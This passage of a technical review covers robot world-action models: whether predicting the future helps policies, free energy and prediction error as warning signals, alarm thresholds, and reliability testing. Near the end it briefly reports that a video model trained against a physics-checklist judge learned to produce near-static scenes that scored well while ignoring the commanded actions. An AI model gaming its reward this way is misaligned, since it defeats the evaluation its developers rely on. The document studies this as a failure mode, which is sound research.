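Six of the seven models succeed about equally often, but some disturb the scene far more than others. Mai and colleagues take this as evidence for predicting the future at run time, though their table only partly supports that view. Fast-WAM, which predicts only in training, disturbs other objects as much as the direct policies do. But VLA-JEPA, which also predicts only in training, disturbs them less than LingBot-VA, which predicts at run time. LingBot-VA's figures come from only one of LIBERO's task groups, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

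Mai and colleagues also analysed the models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features. They labelled each feature as memorised, as a reaction to the present, or as predictive of what comes later. In the part of LingBot-VA that handles the future, 53 per cent of the features were predictive, compared with 7 per cent for Fast-WAM and at most 1.2 per cent for the direct policies.

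The seven models differ in size, training data and design, so no difference between them can be attributed to future prediction alone. Mai and colleagues describe their evidence as associative. Diagnostics such as their measure of smooth movement can also mislead. On RoboTwin, π0.5 looked smooth largely because it failed while hardly moving in 53 per cent of all trials.

### Training on the consequences of actions

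The world-action models described so far learn to predict the future, but most don't learn to predict what a given action will do. GreenWAM learns both. Sidorov and colleagues trained this single network on recordings from 20 families of robots, switching between seven training exercises. In 35 per cent of the examples, the network receives a trajectory of the robot's body and must predict the video, which makes it a forward model. Other examples ask for the trajectory behind a given video, or for video and movement together.

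The network responds to the actions it receives. Sidorov and colleagues multiplied a recorded movement by 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and had the network predict each result from the same starting image. The predicted motion grew with the command, and at zero the video contained less than a fifth of the motion it showed at full strength.

Sidorov and colleagues turned GreenWAM into a policy for RoboTwin by continuing to train it, mostly on predicting video and movement together. One run kept 5 per cent of the training on forward prediction and another 5 per cent on predicting video from an image and a caption, while the other run dropped both. After 2,500 further steps, the run that kept them succeeded 8.0 points more often in randomized scenes, gaining on 31 of the 50 tasks and losing on 9. The two runs did not differ significantly in clean scenes. The researchers connect the gain in randomized scenes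 to a link they found between how accurately the policy predicts such a scene and how often it succeeds there.

This ablation comes closer than any other in these studies to testing forward-model training, but it doesn't isolate the effect, because it removed both exercises at once and only one of them takes an action as input. Both runs also started from a policy already trained on forward prediction, so the ablation measures the effect of stopping that training early, not of omitting it entirely.

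*Forward Dynamics Models* (2026) describes an ablation with four versions of a policy that share the same data, starting point and training budget. The first learns only actions. The second also predicts the future from the current view, without seeing the action. The third, the full version, predicts the future from the action it is about to take, and the prediction error also trains the policy's action features. The fourth makes the same prediction, but the error is blocked from reaching those features. Comparing the last two shows whether a policy learns from its errors in predicting the consequences of its own actions. All four output actions directly at run time, so the comparison concerns training, not planning.

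Other evidence on forward prediction in training is mixed:

- In *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling* (2026), a model first trained to predict video from actions later reached 98.6 per cent on LIBERO as a policy. A model first trained as a policy reached 98.8. Forward training transferred almost perfectly, though at these scores LIBERO can hardly separate good models.
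- *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) added small extra training tasks to a video model and measured how well the actions could then be read from its features. An inverse-dynamics task explained 63 per cent of the variation in the actions and a forward-dynamics task 41 per cent. The measure favours the inverse task, which trains the features to reveal actions.

The wider claim that predicting *some* video in training helps has better support, but it also has limits. In *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026), a physical robot sorting soft parts into kits succeeded in 20 of 20 trials when trained with the video loss and 13 of 20 without it. The 95 per cent intervals, 84 to 100 and 43 to 82, don't overlap. In *X-World* (2026), dropping the video loss from the last stage of training lowered success on LIBERO only from 98.5 to 98.3 per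 cent, while skipping an earlier stage that adapted the video model to robots lowered it to 89.5 per cent. Once a model has learned to predict robot video, further training on video prediction may add little on familiar tasks.

### Where this leaves forward models

None of these robots searches, and even the versions that generate full video produce only one future and the actions that go with it. The dispute over Fast-WAM is therefore about whether a policy should predict the future without being given an action. Both sides agree that a robot can do these tasks without consulting a forward model at run time, which is strong evidence that acting towards a goal doesn't always require one, at least for tasks that people have demonstrated.

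These studies provide much less evidence about whether a forward model would help. None of them compared using a trained network as a policy with using the same network to search. GreenWAM would suit this test because its network can both propose movements and predict the result of any movement it receives. There is some reason to expect search to help, since in clean scenes GreenWAM's policy often correctly predicted that its movement would fail but continued with it anyway. But search could also find movements whose results the network wrongly predicts to be good, as planners with smaller forward models do.

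The studies also don't separate the effect of predicting the future from the effect of broader experience. Under changed conditions on LIBERO, π0.5, which predicts no video but was trained on far more robot data, succeeded in 84.4 per cent of trials and beat Simple-WAM. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger models or for models with that kind of training. On the withheld tasks π0.5 reached only 9.4 per cent, because a policy that predicts no video can't learn from recordings without actions.

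Even the tests with few demonstrations differ greatly from a robot learning only from its own experience. Ten demonstrations for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks make 400 recordings, and the models train on these after training on web-scale video. GLean was trained on only 120 movements. An average forecast may be a good guide to a new scene if the network has trained on many videos of objects being picked up and put down, but a small network trained on 120 movements would have only those movements to average.

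## How to tell when a plan lies outside what the robot has learned

A robot cannot directly check whether its recordings cover its current situation, but it can compute signals that usually change when the recordings don't cover it, such as the gap between predicted and actual sensations. Such a signal is useful if it catches most failures before the robot does any damage and rarely raises false alarms.

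### Free energy as a warning signal

PV-RNN robots already compute free energy at every step, so monitoring it takes no extra computation. In T-GLean, free energy has two parts, and *Incremental Learning of Goal-Directed Actions in a Dynamic Environment by a Robot* describes how they respond to different events. If an object moves unexpectedly, the model no longer fits recent sensations, and the free energy of the past rises. If someone changes the goal midway, the current plan no longer leads to the goal, and the expected free energy of the future rises.

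How free energy changes over time is more informative than its level. When Matsumoto and colleagues' T-GLean network observed a circling agent, it first misidentified the movement as reaching, and free energy spiked, then fell once the network inferred the right goal. When a person copied the humanoid's movement poorly, free energy kept rising. A short rise therefore suggests that the network has mistaken one familiar movement for another, and a lasting rise suggests that the movement matches nothing it has learned. These patterns come from example runs, and the study does not report how often a rise preceded a mistake.

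No single warning threshold would suit every network or every moment. Free energy is high at the start of a normal run, until the network has fitted its latent variables to the situation. It also depends on the network's design. The 2023 study changed the form of the network's output, so its free energy values can't be compared with those from 2022. In Matsumoto and Tani's fork task, adjusting the meta-prior changed the average departure from the prior by a factor of more than 900.

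The warning can also come too late. When the experimenter moved the object just before the humanoid grasped it, free energy rose only after a delay, and the hands sometimes pushed the object in the meantime. A signal computed from sensor data cannot register a change before the sensors detect it.

When the goal changed after the robot had put the object down, the two parts of free energy sometimes moved in opposite directions. In one run, the expected free energy of the future jumped and then began to fall, as if the planner had found a way to the new goal. Meanwhile, the free energy of the past kept rising, so the model was getting worse at explaining what the robot sensed. Adding the two parts can hide this rise. For example, if the future part falls from 5 to 2 while the past part rises from 1 to 3.5, the total falls from 6 to 5.5 and the plan seems to be improving.

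The strongest evidence against relying on free energy alone comes from the same study. After the experimenter taught the robot to cope with a moved object, its grasps became far more accurate, but free energy followed much the same curve as before. Free energy showed that the object had moved, but not whether the robot could deal with the change.

### Failures that these signals miss

A plan can follow the robot's habits and still be wrong. T-GLean's simulated agent cannot sense the obstacle, so if someone moved it onto one of the agent's usual paths, free energy would be low when the agent set off and would rise only after the obstacle had stopped it.

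A strong prior can cause a different kind of failure, in which the sensors register a change but the network doesn't adjust to it. Suppose a moved object creates a prediction error of 2, and the latent variables could remove this error by departing from the prior by a KL divergence of 0.5. The meta-prior multiplies this divergence to give a penalty. With a meta-prior of 1, the penalty is 0.5, which is smaller than the error, so the network adjusts. With a meta-prior of 10, the penalty is 5, so the network keeps its habit and the error remains. This matches the humanoid's behavior at the study's highest setting, where it sometimes pushed the object to its usual grasping point. Monitoring only departures from habit would miss this failure, but monitoring the raw prediction error would detect it.

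A weak prior creates the opposite problem, because the latent variables can then fit almost any recent sensation. Oyama and colleagues measured their network's error in reproducing the sensations it had just been fitted to and its error in predicting the next one. They compared the two errors under a high and a low meta-prior, averaging over four trained networks.

| Interaction with the person | Fall in error on past sensations, low meta-prior | Fall in error on the next sensation, low meta-prior |
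|---|---|---|
| Repeats one learned movement | 67% | 65% |
| Switches between learned movements | 75% | 53% |
| Moves freely | 61% | 20% |

The free interaction used different settings, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But when the person moved freely, fitting the past much better improved prediction only slightly. A monitor should therefore test the model on sensations it has not yet used.

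Oyama and colleagues set the thresholds for switching between the two meta-priors after looking at preliminary runs, and used one set of values for the two structured interactions and another for the free one. In the structured interactions, the chance of switching to the low meta-prior at each step is

P = 1 / (1 + exp((0.040 − E) / 0.005)),

where E is the average error over the last 100 steps. At E = 0.03, below the nominal threshold of 0.04, this gives 12 per cent per step, or 72 per cent over ten steps. In the free interaction, the divisor is 0.001 instead of 0.005, and the chance over ten steps is below 0.1 per cent. The same nominal threshold therefore produces very different behaviour.

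A high error can have more than one cause. If the person has changed the movement, the robot should rely more on its sensors. Oyama and colleagues point out that if a sensor has failed, it may be better to rely on what the network has learned. Their system, however, always relies more on the sensors when the error is high.

Another signal, *excess torque*, doesn't depend on the learned network. It is the difference between the torque a motor applies and the torque the controller's fixed model of the humanoid's body predicts it needs. It rises when something pushes against the arm, even if the plan is habitual. The 2023 study used it to measure how much help the experimenter gave, and found that small corrections were hard to distinguish from sensor noise without written notes. Grasping an object also produces some excess torque, so the signal is better for detecting collisions than for detecting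 poor grips.

### Prediction error and success in GreenWAM

Large world-action models allow a more direct comparison. GreenWAM predicts a short video along with each sequence of actions, and Sidorov and colleagues compared the predicted images with what the robot's head camera recorded after each sequence. They used LPIPS, which uses a trained network to measure how different two images look, and averaged it over each episode. They ran the 50 RoboTwin tasks both in clean scenes like those in the demonstrations and in scenes that the benchmark randomly changes.

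In the changed scenes, the success rate fell from 85 per cent in episodes with the most accurate predictions to 27 per cent in those with the least accurate, which made up a third of all episodes. In clean scenes, it stayed between 86 and 96 per cent for all but the 6 per cent of episodes with the largest errors. Prediction error was therefore much more strongly related to success in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones.

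Sidorov and colleagues reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures from each setting to find out why. In 19 of the 20 clean failures, the model had correctly predicted the bad outcome, such as a block that the gripper never released or blocks stacked in the wrong order. The prediction error was low because the robot did what the predicted video showed. In 13 of the 20 failures in changed scenes, the model had misread the scene. Sometimes the robot grasped the wrong object and the predicted video showed it doing so, so prediction error may again be low.

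The failures in clean scenes suggest a different check. If the predicted video shows the blocks going into the wrong order, a program that compares the video with the instruction could reject the plan before the robot moves. Prediction error can't catch the mistake that early, because the robot has to act before there is a real image to compare with the prediction. In the changed scenes, Sidorov and colleagues did find that prediction error gave some early warning. Episodes with accurate predictions over the first 100 steps succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones. But checking more often can lower success if every check leads to a new plan. When the robot replanned after 8 predicted steps instead of 16, its success in clean scenes fell by about 15 points.

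The link between error and success may also come partly from differences between tasks. A task with many moving objects is harder to predict and harder to do, so it would add failures to the high-error group even if poor prediction caused none of them. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare episodes of the same task.

### What a single threshold would catch

Suppose an engineer sets an alarm for episodes with errors above 0.07, the group with the largest errors. In its main benchmark test, the policy succeeded in 48 per cent of episodes overall in changed scenes. If its success rate was the same in this run, 300 episodes would divide as follows.

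| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 73 | 27 | 100 |
| No alarm | 83 | 117 | 200 |
| Total | 156 | 144 | 300 |

The alarm would catch 47 per cent of the failures and go off in 19 per cent of the successful episodes. More than four in ten of the episodes without an alarm would fail. A lower threshold would catch more failures but interrupt more successful episodes. Even the group with the most accurate predictions failed 15 per cent of the time, so the alarm would miss some failures unless it went off in nearly every episode.

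The alarm would help less in clean scenes. The policy failed in about 13 per cent of the 300 clean episodes, or 39. The alarm would flag the 6 per cent with the largest errors, or 18 episodes, so even if all of those failed, it would miss 21 of the 39 failures.

An alarm of this quality would be almost useless on a more reliable robot. Suppose a robot fails once in a hundred episodes, and the alarm still goes off in 47 per cent of failures and 19 per cent of successes. In 10,000 episodes, it would catch 47 of the 100 failures and produce about 1,900 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 40 would be real. People responding to such alarms soon stop taking them seriously.

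A method called *conformal prediction* lets engineers limit the rate of false alarms in advance, even with no recorded failures. For example, they can record the error in 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th smallest. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold. The method doesn't limit the number of missed failures, and its guarantee no longer holds when the conditions change.

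### Checks before the robot moves

A planner that uses a forward model can check the model's predictions before acting. *WB-RSI* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the Unitree G1 humanoid that acts on a prediction only if the prediction passes a set of checks. The system lists a few candidate movements and discards any that break the robot's limits or match a recorded failure. A forward model then predicts two seconds of video for each remaining movement.

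Before the robot lifts a box in simulation, the box has to be detectable in at least 18 of the 20 predicted frames and four of the last five. The predicted lifts of the candidate movements also have to differ by at least 2 mm, because a smaller difference is not a reason to prefer one. For carrying, a candidate has to bring the box at least 15 cm closer to its destination and beat the next best by 1.5 cm. If no candidate passes, the system asks a large language model to choose, using the current images and a record of the attempt so far. After the movement, the system uses sensor readings to check whether it worked.

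These checks test whether the prediction is clear enough to support a choice, not whether it is true. If the model predicts a clean lift of a box that will slip, the plan still passes. Zhang and colleagues describe the scores as "relative estimates, not calibrated success probabilities".

The system completed 18 of 20 simulated box transfers with barriers and sudden sideways pushes, compared with 17 for a version in which the language model made every decision. That difference could easily be due to chance. One of the 18 successes was a run restarted after a technical interruption, and counting it as a failure would make the scores equal. The clear benefit was that the system used 58,000 language-model tokens per task instead of 128,000. The experiment doesn't show whether the checks prevented failures, because it didn't include a version that always acted on the best-scoring prediction,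 whether or not it passed them.

The evidence for keeping a record of past failures is better. In a separate test with the forward model switched off, the robot completed 38 of 60 tasks when it could consult its earlier successes and 48 when it could also consult its failures. The 95 per cent intervals for the success rates, 51 to 74 per cent and 68 to 88 per cent, overlap slightly. The failure records stopped the robot from repeating badly aligned contacts, but they can only block mistakes that resemble earlier ones.

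Repeating a check does not help if it fails for the same reason each time. Before touching anything, the robot has to confirm from colour and depth images that the target is properly in view. On one bottle, the colour test overlooked the cap, which was a different colour from the rest, and the check wrongly cleared the robot to proceed six times from the same viewpoint. If a check misses one problem in ten and its errors are independent, six checks in a row would all miss only one problem in a million. Here the errors had the same cause, so the five repeats did not make the result more reliable.

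### Ranking policies inside a learned model

Engineers can also use a forward model to evaluate a robot's whole policy before letting it handle real objects. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six published policies and a video model called HF-WM. Each policy had attempted the same 90 sessions on real robots. HF-WM predicted a video of each session from the first image and the policy's actions, and GPT-5 judged whether the video showed success. The correlation between the predicted and real success rates was 0.983.

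With only six policies, the 95 per cent interval for that correlation runs from about 0.85 to 0.998. This is good evidence that the model can separate strong policies from weak ones, but poor evidence that it can separate two similar policies. Even the real success rates are uncertain by about 10 points either way for policies that succeed in around half of 90 sessions.

A high correlation also doesn't show how often a policy will actually fail. If the model overrated every policy by 20 points, the correlation would still be perfect. The model could get every policy's total right while predicting success in sessions that failed and failure in sessions that succeeded. The ranking is therefore not evidence that the model can warn about a particular plan. To measure that, Tu and colleagues would have to report how often the model predicted a session's outcome correctly.

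The actions also seem to come from the real sessions. If so, they include the policy's reactions to what happened, such as a second attempt after a missed grasp, and these may help the model predict the outcome. An engineer assessing a new policy without a robot would have no recorded actions to use. The policy would have to react to the model's own video, and each error in the video could change the policy's next action.

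The greatest danger is a model trained mostly on successful demonstrations, because its videos may drift towards success and lead the robot to accept bad plans. Tu and colleagues tested seven models on 100 successful and 100 failed real executions. To measure how faithfully each video followed the robot's actions, they used an inverse model to infer the actions from the video and compared them with the real ones. The error rose from 0.445 on successes to 0.712 on failures for OSCAR, the strongest earlier model, but only from 0.328 to 0.336 for HF-WM.

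To train HF-WM partly on failures, Tu and colleagues altered the actions in successful recordings, for example by opening the gripper while it was holding something. No real video exists of what would have followed, so they had the model generate four videos for each altered sequence and rewarded the better ones. The reward came partly from a network that judged whether the robot in the video followed the actions, and partly from a language model that went through a checklist of physical errors, such as objects floating without support.

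This stage lowered the error in following actions from 0.355 to 0.332, a small gain compared with those from the earlier training on robot and human videos. When Tu and colleagues used only the physical checklist, the model tended to produce scenes in which almost nothing moved. These scenes scored well because they broke few physical laws, even though they contradicted the robot's actions. Learned judges can therefore be exploited in the same way as learned models in a search.

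### How many trials a claim of reliability needs

The robot still needs to be tested, even with all of these signals. If it fails in 1 per cent of trials, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 299. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, therefore takes about 300 trials in a row without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to 473.

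| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

After ten rounds of practice, Zhang and colleagues' system completed all 30 of its final box-transfer tests in simulation, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of 9.5 per cent. Each full-length transfer took about two minutes, so 300 transfers would take about ten hours.

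The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the robot. GreenWAM's policy succeeded in 87 per cent of clean scenes and 48 per cent of changed ones, so clean trials alone could not have revealed its failure rate in changed scenes, however many were run. Repeating one arrangement of objects 300 times gives little more information than trying it a few times. Retraining the robot or adding to its memory changes the system, so earlier trials are then only indirect evidence of how it will perform.

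Testing an alarm takes even longer, because only failed trials can be used to measure how often it misses a failure. An alarm has to catch 29 failures out of 29 to support the claim that it misses fewer than one in ten, because an alarm that missed one in ten would still catch all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 per cent. A robot that fails once in a hundred trials would need about 2,900 trials to produce 29 failures. Researchers can shorten the test by provoking failures, as the experimenter did by moving the object before the humanoid's grasp, but the result then applies only to the kinds of failure they provoked.
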